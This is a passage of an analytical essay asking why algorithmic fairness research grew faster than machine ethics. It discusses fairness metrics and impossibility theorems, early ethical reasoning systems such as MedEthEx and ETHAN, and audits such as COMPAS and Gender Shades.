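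The dates suggest that measurable definitions alone were not enough to make fairness research grow. Researchers published methods for demographic parity in 2009, and those who studied educational and hiring tests had used similar formulas in the 1960s and 1970s. The Adult and German Credit datasets were also public, so researchers had data to test these methods on. Yet Hort and colleagues found fewer than ten papers on bias mitigation in each year from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018.

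Usage only partly supports the idea that demographic parity was too crude and that the field had to wait for the better definitions of 2016. Equal opportunity and equalized odds did become popular, but even after the field took off, the most common metric was still the difference in selection rates, which measures demographic parity. Another 60 papers used the ratio of the same two rates. Measurable definitions seem to have made rapid growth possible once something else had drawn people in.

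### Why the impossibility results produced more research

The impossibility theorems prove that certain combinations of fairness definitions cannot be satisfied together under stated conditions, though each definition can be satisfied by itself. Each of those conditions gave researchers a problem to work on.

The original papers had already done some of the work. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for the most accurate scores that satisfy all three conditions when groups have equal base rates. Chouldechova asked how much harm unequal errors do. In her simplest model, a court gives the maximum penalty to everyone with a high score and the minimum to everyone else. The difference in average penalty between two groups is then the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' rates of high scores. If the penalties are ten months apart and the false positive rates differ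 by 20 percentage points, people in the higher-rate group who would not have reoffended serve two months longer, on average, than such people in the other group.

Other researchers changed the definitions, and *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* describes several of these efforts. Statistical definitions protect the average member of a group, so a classifier can treat women fairly on average and still treat older women badly. Researchers responded by requiring parity across a huge number of overlapping groups. Others tried to make individual fairness workable by letting the algorithm consult a judge who can recognise an unfair decision but cannot supply the measure d. Still others studied how systems interact and found that a combination of fair components is often unfair.

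The exactness of the definitions made this possible. Two people who disagree about whether justice concerns opportunities or results usually cannot prove how far apart their views are. If they write their views as equations in the same variables, a researcher can calculate when the equations conflict, how much they conflict on a given dataset, and what would be lost by switching from one to the other. Hort and colleagues counted 109 metrics. Many are variants of a few ideas, but each gave researchers something more to compare, optimise or prove results about.

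It is hard to say how much the theorems added to the field's growth. The number of papers rose soon after the theorems appeared, but the dispute over COMPAS that had prompted them was also attracting people to the field at the time.

### What the formulas leave out

Critics object that the metrics measure something other than justice. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews treated fairness as the absence of discrimination in a system's results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. The 25 articles emphasised history, structural inequality and power. Valença and de Souza Santos had planned to examine which metrics each side used, but found that the question did not apply to the humanities and social sciences. They conclude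 that the engineers' metrics focus on how results are distributed and do not necessarily address the causes of discrimination.

Suppose that the company in the hiring example learns who is qualified from managers' ratings instead of from licences. The managers have wrongly rated 100 qualified people in group B as unqualified, and the classifier has learned to reject all of them. According to the records, 120 of 200 qualified people in group B are on the shortlist, or 60%, the same as in group A. In fact group B has 300 qualified people, so its true positive rate is 40%. The classifier appears to satisfy equal opportunity because the managers' ratings, including the errors, are used as ground truth, the answers that count as correct when someone tests the system.

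Better records would not solve the whole problem, as Hardt and colleagues showed with two hypothetical lenders. One uses an applicant's financial history and adjusts the score for race or a proxy for it, such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which differs between racial groups and directly affects whether people repay. Only the first lender's method looks like racial profiling. But they constructed the two cases so that race, repayment and score are related in exactly the same way in both, so no metric that uses only those three quantities can distinguish the lenders.

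They reply that the metrics are for "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". An investigator can use a gap in true positive rates to decide where to look, but people who know the domain have to find out what caused it. Chouldechova likewise wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Some researchers have also tried to include causes in the formulas, and Hort and colleagues found 27 metrics that rely on causal reasoning. One well-known example, counterfactual fairness, requires that the prediction for a person would have been the same if her protected attribute had been different.

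I find the reply convincing about what a metric can do, but less convincing about how researchers used the metrics.

Dwork and colleagues offered their definition as an "absolute guarantee of fairness" that would free a company from regulatory concerns. In the survey by Hort and colleagues, 45% of the papers with experiments used only one metric, which is not enough to show the conflicts between metrics that the impossibility theorems describe. The objection that metrics are too narrow mattered less for the field's growth than it does for justice, because researchers could make progress on a metric even if it didn't capture everything that people mean by fairness.

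### Language models

The group metrics assume that a system makes decisions and that each is right or wrong. In a study of 45 reviews from 2017 to 2025, Valença and de Souza Santos found that the common metrics are still calculated from counts of a yes-or-no classifier's correct and incorrect answers. How well these metrics apply to language models therefore depends on the task.

The definitions remain easy to apply when an employer has a language model read applications and answer "shortlist" or "reject". A researcher still needs only each applicant's group, the model's answer and the correct answer. The impossibility results also apply, since they hold for any method of producing the decisions.

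Methods for improving a fairness score transfer less easily to large language models. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm trains a new classifier in every round, but a company that rents access to a large language model usually cannot retrain it repeatedly. Hardt and colleagues' method is more practical if the model outputs a usable score for each case, because it only adjusts the cut-offs after training.

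Open-ended writing is harder to measure. If the employer asks the model to write feedback to rejected applicants, there is no list of correct letters and no obvious equivalent of a false positive. A researcher could ask people to grade each letter as encouraging or discouraging and compare the grades across groups, but the result would depend on the graders' biases as well as the model's. She could also test the model for stereotypes. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* describes an early test of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. In the embeddings tested, "doctor" was closer to "man" than to "woman". Such a test needs no correct answers, but it does not measure how often the association would keep a woman from getting an interview.

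Individual fairness seems to fit language models better, because Dwork and colleagues defined it for systems that assign each person probabilities over possible outcomes, and a language model assigns probabilities to possible texts. A researcher could change only the name on an application and compare the letters the model writes. But the simplest distance Dwork and colleagues use counts two differently worded letters as different outcomes even if they say the same thing. The researcher would need a measure of how much two texts differ in ways that matter to the applicant, as well as the measure of similarity between people, which was already hard to find.

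## What did machine ethics build, and why were its results hard to compare?

By 2018, machine ethicists had described 48 machines, but a result from one was seldom much use for understanding another. They could rarely compute the same formula on the same dataset, as fairness researchers could when they disagreed about a classifier. Three machines illustrate the problem: an adviser for health workers, a planner for unmanned aircraft, and a robot that predicts the effects of its own actions.

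### A medical adviser that learned from four cases

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, an adviser built for a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The health worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final.

The design follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued that people have several *prima facie* duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. For instance, people should keep their promises, but they may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing. They wanted a program to learn a *decision principle*, a general rule for settling conflicts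 between duties, from cases on which ethicists agree. They started with three duties from a well-known theory of medical ethics: nonmaleficence (avoid harm), beneficence (improve the patient's life) and respect for autonomy (let the patient decide).

Each action gets a score for each duty, on a scale from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, which requires that he understands his situation and that neither outside pressure nor things like pain or irrational fear are driving the decision. Otherwise it scores +1. The team trained the program on four cases, shown here with the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy in that order:

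| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Correct action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for an infection that will probably kill him, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| A drug that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
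| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The last column gives the correct action's scores minus the other action's. In the antibiotic case, accepting is four points worse on both harm and benefit, and three points better on autonomy. It is still the correct action, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body.

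The program then looks for rules that fit these cases, using a technique called inductive logic programming. Each case supplies a positive example (the correct action is preferable to the other) and a negative example (the same pair in reverse). The program searches for logical conditions that cover every positive example and no negative one. It learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

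- It leads by at least 3 on autonomy.
- It trails by no more than 1 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy.
- It leads by at least 1 on nonmaleficence and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It leads by at least 3 on beneficence and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.

Suppose a new patient refuses the same antibiotic for the same infection, this time because he wrongly believes it is poisonous. His decision is no longer fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2. Trying again now leads by 4 on nonmaleficence and 4 on beneficence and trails by 2 on autonomy. That meets the third condition, so the program advises the health worker to try again. This one-point change reverses the advice. A person chooses the score with the help of questions from the program, but much of the moral difficulty lies in deciding whether the refusal is really the patient's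 own.

Under the learned principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that this agrees with Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good.

A simpler program would give each duty a weight and add up the weighted scores, as one of the Andersons' earlier systems did. Anderson and colleagues considered weights too crude, and their own cases bear them out. Let n, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The correct action must have the higher total, so the weighted differences must add up to more than zero:

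- Antibiotic: −4n − 4b + 3a > 0, which means n + b < 0.75a.
- Chemotherapy: 2n + 2b − 2a > 0, which means n + b > a.

No positive weights satisfy both. The logical conditions can, because a fully autonomous refusal settles the matter alone, however bad the other scores are.

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit and two kinds of refusal. After training on four cases, the program generalised correctly to the other 14, though this is a very small set. The correct actions came from the writings of two bioethicists and from the team's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues describe as reflecting a general consensus. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, notes that nobody tested the program with users in a real setting.

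The Andersons later programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to use essentially the same principle to decide when to remind a patient to take medicine (Anderson and Anderson, 2010, *Robot Be Good*). A doctor enters when the medicine is due, how much harm or lost benefit could follow from missing it, and how quickly. The robot recalculates the duty scores as time passes. It reminds the patient once the principle ranks reminding above staying silent, and emails the doctor if the patient keeps refusing and could suffer as a result. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to act on an ethical principle.

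### A proof and a simulation

ETHAN, a system by the computer scientist Louise Dennis and colleagues, chooses plans for unmanned aircraft when civil aviation rules conflict. As Tolmeijer and colleagues summarise it, the system ranks four principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself and do not damage property. When every available plan violates a principle, it picks the plan with the smallest violation. Suppose an aircraft loses power and can come down on a busy road, in a field of cattle or on an empty shed. If the aircraft would be damaged equally in each case, ETHAN chooses the shed.

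Dennis and colleagues evaluated their planner by *model checking* rather than by asking ethicists whether they approved of its choices. In model checking, a researcher writes a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a program searches the model exhaustively for any state that breaks a stated requirement. This let them prove that the planner always selects the least bad plan according to the ranking. The proof does not show whether the ranking is right. Nallur adds that the proof assumes the designers have foreseen the context in which the aircraft will operate.

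The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues gave a robot a *consequence engine*, a simulator that used a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict the results of its actions. In their early experiments, another robot stood in for a human walking towards a hole in the ground, and the robot with the engine had to decide whether and how to intervene.

Nallur describes a later version, which Winfield built with Dieter Vanderelst. Ordinary control software turns a goal such as delivering a package into tasks and then into movements. Every few seconds, the consequence engine simulates what will happen if the robot carries on, and penalises any predicted outcome that breaks one of Asimov's three laws. Harm to a human carries the largest penalty, disobedience a smaller one and damage to the robot the smallest. Suppose these penalties are 100, 10 and 1, and a human is walking towards danger.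 If the robot continues with its delivery, the human reaches the danger and the penalty is 100. If it abandons the delivery to block the human's path, it disobeys an order and risks a collision, and the penalty is 11. The engine therefore interrupts the delivery and sets a new goal of blocking the human's path. The robot then resumes the delivery.

No theorem guarantees this behaviour, and the designers have to check it with slow, expensive experiments. Nallur calls the arrangement fragile because a small mistake in the penalty code, even a typo, could reverse the robot's priorities.

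Vanderelst and Winfield also used a Nao robot, but the two teams' results can't be ranked because they defined success differently. One Nao succeeds if it reminds a patient at the times recommended by a principle drawn from ethicists' judgments. The other succeeds if it keeps a stand-in for a human out of danger. ETHAN succeeds if a proof can be completed. Running any of the three systems on another's test would require a substantial redesign.

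### What a survey of the machines found

The same problem appears across the machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues examined. Over half of the papers gave no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a statement that the results looked reasonable. The rest used tests or formal proofs. Almost three in four of the systems belonged to no particular domain, such as medicine or driving, so there was no obvious group of practitioners to judge their output.

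Logical reasoning was the most common technique. Only about 10% of the papers relied purely on learning, and about a quarter combined several techniques. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that rules were popular because they correspond directly to *deontological* ethics, which judges actions by duties and rules. Few authors published their code, so other researchers could seldom rerun a system.

The systems also took different kinds of input. About 36% needed cases written in logic, 30% used ordinary or structured language, 21% used numbers and 34% used real or simulated sensor data, with some systems taking more than one kind. Only 27% processed their input automatically. For the others, somebody had to prepare each case by hand, as the health worker does when she scores the duties for MedEthEx. To test the systems on a shared set of cases, researchers would therefore have had to translate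 the cases into several formats and make moral judgments each time about which facts to include.

Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded that the field had few datasets, no benchmarks, no agreed tasks and no consensus on the correct output. Even classifying the machines by ethical theory caused disagreement. Two philosophers and a computer scientist assessed each paper separately and discussed their differences over several rounds, but they never agreed on four of the papers. Of the 18 system builders who commented on a draft, 12 proposed changes or further citations, though most of the changes were minor. One program gives an agent three moral duties, but Tolmeijer and colleagues class it as mainly *consequentialist* (judging actions by their results) because it follows the duties in whatever way produces the most good overall.

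### Whose judgment counts as correct?

Testing a machine ethics system requires a ground truth, which could come from lay people, experts or the law. By the survey's classification, researchers tested 16 of the systems against at least one of these: six against lay judgments, five against expert judgments, one against both, and four against laws, which for Winfield's robots came from science fiction.

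Lay opinion is relatively easy to collect, but it varies between cultures and can be divided within a single country, as it is in the United States over abortion and euthanasia. A majority can also be wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that much of the world broadly accepted slavery until about 150 years ago. Researchers who use lay opinion also have to decide whose views to include, how to collect them and how to combine them. A system could therefore respond differently to the same moral problem because its designers polled different people.

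Expert ethicists can correct a prejudiced majority, but they disagree about fundamental questions, and some researchers doubt that they are better at moral judgment than anyone else. The Andersons avoided these disagreements by choosing cases on which experts agree. They did the same on a larger scale with GenEth, a program they date to 2012–14, which learns principles from many kinds of dilemma. It passes their "Ethical Turing Test" if it performs as an ethical expert would. This is a sensible way to start, but a perfect score would be little evidence of how the program handles cases that divide the experts. The researchers who build the system also choose which cases count as settled.

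The law has the advantage of already being written down and enforced by courts, but it ignores most of everyday morality. Lying is legal in most contexts, yet people would be outraged if a supposedly moral machine lied to them all the time. Legal standards suit restrictions in specialised fields, such as the laws of war for armed robots, but some of these are hard to turn into tests. For example, an attack must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose, and Nallur writes that no known system can assess this.

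Rulings by professional bodies fall somewhere between expert opinion and law. An American engineering society had published rulings on ethical cases, and the computer scientist Bruce McLaren used them to build SIROCCO, a program that finds the earlier rulings and the sections of the society's code of ethics most relevant to a new case. Researchers could have used the rulings as a common dataset, but only to test systems that handled engineering cases. Each ruling also had to be rewritten in a special language before SIROCCO could use it.

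Other researchers tried to do without an independent standard. Nallur found that many tested their system on a well-known dilemma and counted it as a success if it resolved the dilemma in a particular way. A common choice is the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Philosophers use this case because plausible theories disagree about it. If a utilitarian program diverts the trolley, its developers have shown that they implemented utilitarianism, which is useful to know, but not that the program is more ethical than one that does not divert it.

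### Separate clusters of researchers

Tolmeijer and colleagues interpret these findings with a scheme from Richard Whitley, a sociologist of science, who describes research fields along four dimensions. Two concern *task uncertainty*, or how far researchers disagree about their work:

- *Technical task uncertainty* is high when researchers use varied methods and cannot easily agree on what a result means. Tolmeijer and colleagues rate machine ethics high.
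- *Strategic task uncertainty* is high when researchers disagree about which problems matter. They rate it high again, since some people in the field work on theory and others on implementation, and they favour different moral theories.

The other two concern how much researchers depend on one another:

- *Functional dependence* is the degree to which they need one another's results and resources. The rating is medium. Anyone with a computer can contribute, but a contribution depends on other people's results and on the field's acceptance.
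- *Strategic dependence* is the degree to which they need their peers' approval to gain a reputation. The rating is high, because without shared standards there is little else to go by.

A field with this profile may become what Whitley calls a *polycentric oligarchy*, with several independent clusters of researchers who confirm one another's assumptions and have little contact with clusters that hold different views. Tolmeijer and colleagues think they see three such clusters in machine ethics. One studies norms in groups of interacting programs, another translates ethical theories into logic, and the third applies modern learning methods.

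The lack of a common test may have slowed the growth of machine ethics. A doctoral student who joins the scheme's logic cluster can't show that her system beats one from the learning cluster, so she has to persuade senior people in her own cluster that her formalism is interesting. A student who entered fairness research in 2018 could download the Adult dataset, beat a published method on demographic parity and report the numbers. Reviewers could check the result without sharing the student's view of justice, even if they found the work dull.

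The evidence for the clusters is thin, however. Tolmeijer and colleagues identify them only "at first glance" and do not analyse who cites whom. It is also unclear which is cause and which is effect. Fragmentation can keep a field small, but a small field may also lack the people to build datasets and the rivals who would want to compare scores.

### A missing measure or unfashionable methods?

One simple explanation for the difference in growth is that machine ethics researchers had no shared measure of success. MedEthEx was measured by the share of 18 cases in which it agreed with ethicists, and the other tested systems had their own measures.

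Fairness researchers did not agree on a single standard either, but they could still compare methods because a group metric applies to any classifier that produces a decision for each person, however it works. The philosophical problem of moral truth therefore does not fully explain why results in machine ethics were harder to compare. Machine ethicists could have adopted an imperfect standard by convention, as fairness researchers did, but this would have been harder because their machines had such different inputs and outputs.

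Another explanation is that machine ethicists used the wrong tools for the period. Most of their systems used hand-written rules and logic, while AI research was turning to statistical learning from large amounts of data. Anyone who trained classifiers could use Agarwal and colleagues' fairness method. A machine learning researcher who wanted to build on a system in *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, would first have had to learn a different branch of computer science, and could not have expected her usual colleagues to read the result.

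Machine ethicists chose logic because the founders wanted machines that could cite a principle for each decision, and logic makes this easy. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that verified ethical behaviour does not justify trust in a machine unless it can also explain its decisions. On this view, a neural network that gave the right answers without reasons would not have achieved the project's aim. Yet Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only about 35% of the machines explained their output, so many had neither the benefits of statistical learning nor the explanations that were supposed to compensate.

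The 10% figure for pure learning may also be somewhat too low, because Tolmeijer and colleagues mainly surveyed systems with an explicit ethical theory. They acknowledge that this left out some work on moral views that emerge from human data. The founders also did not reject learning altogether. MedEthEx learned its principle from four cases and their reversals, whereas other methods need thousands of examples and improve as the data grow. Its learning method also returns readable rules.

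Some machine ethicists did try switching to machine learning. One team proposed *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and tested it on two moral dilemmas. Nallur points out that the designer must still write a function that rewards ethical behaviour, using only what the program can observe. Choosing the rewards therefore raises the same problem of ground truth. Other learning methods need labelled examples, which fairness researchers could get much more easily because courts, banks and census offices had already recorded decisions and outcomes for their own purposes. No institution kept comparable records of whether a nurse was right to remind a patient a third time, so machine ethicists had to collect such judgments themselves.

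The two explanations are therefore partly the same. Statistical learning requires data and a score to optimise, so it was hard to adopt in a field that had no shared version of either. I think the missing measure is the deeper problem, because a change of technique would not have supplied one, whereas a shared test could have been used on both logical and statistical systems. The evidence cannot settle this, because the learning-based systems in the survey are few and mostly too recent to show whether they would have attracted more followers than the logical ones.

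Even a shared measure would not have guaranteed rapid growth, as the slow start of fairness research shows.

### Do everyday cases solve the problem?

Tolmeijer and colleagues warn against exaggerating the difficulty of moral evaluation. Runaway trolleys are very rare. In many ordinary situations, they argue, lay people and experts widely agree on what behaviour is acceptable, and designers can confine machines to those situations. Anderson and Anderson similarly claim that most ethicists would agree about what is permissible in particular situations in the kinds of settings where robots are likely to work. Where most would not agree, the Andersons think machines should not make autonomous decisions at all.

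This is a good reply to the claim that machine ethics is impossible because nobody agrees about morality. A care robot that ignores a resident's cry for help has failed under any plausible theory. But the reply works less well as a rule for deployment, because not acting also has consequences. If experts disagree about whether the robot should report a patient who has stopped taking his medicine, a robot that does nothing leaves him unreported. Tolmeijer and colleagues make this point themselves in discussing whether machines should act in cases without consensus.

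The reply also makes the lack of benchmarks harder to excuse. If people agree about everyday cases, researchers could have written down a few hundred for one domain, asked practitioners for the answers and published the set. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend almost exactly this, and consider it as important as building the machines. Such a set would have suited a reminder robot or a driving system. It would have been less useful to most projects, which had no domain, because a general logic of obligation can't be tested on cases from medicine or traffic until somebody adds the relevant facts and rules.

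Such a benchmark might have been too easy in one respect. A one-sentence rule decides all 18 MedEthEx cases, and a program that has learned it cannot improve further. Deriving the scores from a real situation is harder. A person can often tell that a resident is in distress, or that a refusal comes from fear, without being able to list the cues. Most of the machines in the survey received such facts as input. A test that started from raw descriptions or recordings would have left plenty of room for progress, and it would have required the statistical methods that most of the field did not use. Larger collections of everyday moral judgments came only with later benchmarks.

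## Did visible harm from deployed systems make the difference?

Researchers had formulas for fairness and data to test them on by 2009, but they published few papers on it until 2017. A popular explanation is that the field grew only after investigators found deployed systems treating groups unequally, and that machine ethics stayed small because it had no such scandals. Four investigations from 2013 to 2019 are the best evidence for this explanation.

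### Names and arrest records

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) began with an ad that appeared when Sweeney searched for her own name. The ad wrongly suggested that she had an arrest record. Google's AdSense program had placed it for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records.

To test whether such ads varied by race, Sweeney took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names that parents gave mostly to black or mostly to white babies. She found 2,184 full names of real people with these first names. Among those whose race was clear from a photograph, 88% of the people with "black" names were black and 96% of those with "white" names were white. In the autumn of 2012 she searched for every full name on google.com and reuters.com, clearing the browser's stored data each time.

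On the Reuters site, the word "arrest" appeared in 291 of the 488 Instant Checkmate ads for black-identifying names (60%) and in 308 of the 638 for white-identifying names (48%). A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. On Google's own site, 92% of the company's ads for black-identifying names suggested an arrest or a criminal record, against 80% for white-identifying names. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

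Sweeney could not establish who was responsible. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, Google's software may have learned the pattern from people's clicks on ads.

Sweeney's study showed that an outsider could test a commercial system without seeing its code, and others soon ran similar experiments. But fairness research did not grow quickly in response, at least by Hort and colleagues' count of papers on bias mitigation. That count leaves out audits like Sweeney's, so it may miss some of her influence.

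### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a program courts used to predict reoffending. *Machine Bias* opened with two people from Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a black teenager, had a high risk score but was not charged with any new crime. Vernon Prater, a white man with a more serious record, had a low score but later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse.

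Two people prove little about a program that scores thousands. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* supplied the statistics. Under Florida's open-records law, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They had long enough records for 7,214 people:

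| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high score. When the reporters counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the ratio rose to about three (16% against 5%). They also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar records, ages and later behaviour. This last result is less certain because it depends on how the statistical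 model adjusts for age.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis. It told ProPublica which kinds of facts the formula used, such as education and employment, but refused to disclose the calculations. In a technical reply that July, its researchers argued that the proper test was whether a given score meant the same thing for both races. By that standard COMPAS does fairly well even on ProPublica's figures, as the third row shows. Both sides had measured a real property of the scores, and the impossibility theorems explain why a seller could not have met both standards.

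The argument could continue because ProPublica put its data and calculations online. Anyone with a new definition of fairness could test it on real court records, which helped make COMPAS one of the field's standard datasets. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, credits the data with fuelling both debate and research in a field that was just forming.

Barenstein also found a mistake in ProPublica's datasets. ProPublica had dropped people who did not reoffend if it lacked two years of records for them, but it kept reoffenders with equally short records. The datasets therefore make reoffending look more common than it was, which distorts the third row of the table. The first two rows are unaffected because each covers only people who reoffended or only people who did not. By 2019 researchers had been testing methods on the flawed files for three years. The quality of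 the data evidently mattered less to the field's growth than its availability and the fame of the case.

### Faces and patients

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80% in one and 86% in another), so a program could score well on them and still do badly on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified their skin types. The error rates were:

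| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus precision, but their figures only add up if it is the share of each group's faces that the program got wrong.)

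The European photographs were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were good and showed members of parliament with many skin types. Microsoft's program classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman in them correctly but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

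Buolamwini and Gebru offered their photographs to other researchers, and the three companies whose systems they had tested made changes. A follow-up audit by Raji and Buolamwini in 2019 found that all three had released new versions that made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. This is clearer evidence of influence than a citation in a policy document. It is weaker evidence about the field's growth, because fairness research was already large enough to have a conference when Buolamwini and Gebru published the study at the first FAT* in February 2018.

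The health-care study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), came later still. It examined a program that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, such as visits from a dedicated team of nurses. By industry estimates, programs of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the program's inputs, its predictions and data on later health for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, whereas most auditors see only a system's output.

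The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The gap arose because the program predicted how much a patient would cost and used that as a measure of need. In the hospital's records, black patients had 58% more active illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more, partly because they had worse access to care. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill black patients are.

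To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a black patient just below it, and swapped them if the black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the black patient in the next pair no longer had more. The share of black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

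### What the four cases have in common

| Study | Product | Gap between groups | What others could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney | Ads from Instant Checkmate, placed by Google | 60% against 48% of ads mention an arrest | The procedure |
| ProPublica | COMPAS | 45% against 23% of people who did not reoffend get a medium or high score | Scores and criminal histories |
| Buolamwini and Gebru | Microsoft, IBM and Face++ | Up to 34.7% error against at most 0.8% | 1,270 labelled faces |
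| Obermeyer and colleagues | Not named by the researchers; the press identified Optum | 4.8 against 3.8 chronic conditions at the same score | Artificial records modelled on the real ones |

Each study found a measurable difference between groups in a product that people were using. Only two of them, ProPublica's and Buolamwini and Gebru's, also named the product and released the real data. Sweeney's results were hard to check later because Google and its advertisers keep changing the ads they show. Obermeyer and colleagues could not release the patients' records because of medical privacy.

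These studies provide less direct evidence of harm than their reputation suggests. Sweeney did not find anyone who had lost a job because of an ad. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests, but did not measure whether judges kept people in jail longer because of the scores. Mislabelling a politician's sex in Buolamwini and Gebru's test hurt nobody, though they had good reason to worry about similar errors in the software that police use to identify suspects. The study of patients comes closest to showing harm, because the score determined who got help. All four studies documented a disparity, and readers could easily imagine the injuries that would follow.

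### What could machine ethics point to?

Machine ethicists did have an example from a deployed system, a computer that kept Colin Allen from buying petrol. But the example described one man's inconvenience, and nobody counted how many other customers the system had blocked. If someone had counted them and compared the rates by race, the result would have been a study of fairness.

Driverless cars gave machine ethics far more publicity. In 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked whom it should kill. For example, the car might hit two elderly pedestrians if it carried straight on, or a child if it swerved. The scenarios varied in details such as the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine Experiment*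 (Awad et al., 2018) reported results from about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Most visitors preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between regions.

Few studies in either field have reached so many people, and Awad and colleagues released their data. The data record what website visitors would want a car to do. They include no decisions made by cars, and nobody knew of a deployed car that had faced such a choice. Cars of that period also could not have recognised a pedestrian's social status. A researcher could use the data to study public opinion, or to build a program that imitated it, but not to show that a manufacturer's product was doing something wrong.

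The debate had some effect on policy. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving said that cars must not choose between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features. Regulators could adopt this rule without requiring anyone to build a moral reasoner, because a car that has no information about these features can't use them to choose.

### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The case involved a named company, an identifiable victim and a much graver injury than any in the four fairness studies. If severe harm were enough to make a field grow, this case should have helped machine ethics.

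The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash as a safety failure. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving and relied on a human operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at her phone. In its 2019 report, the board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management.

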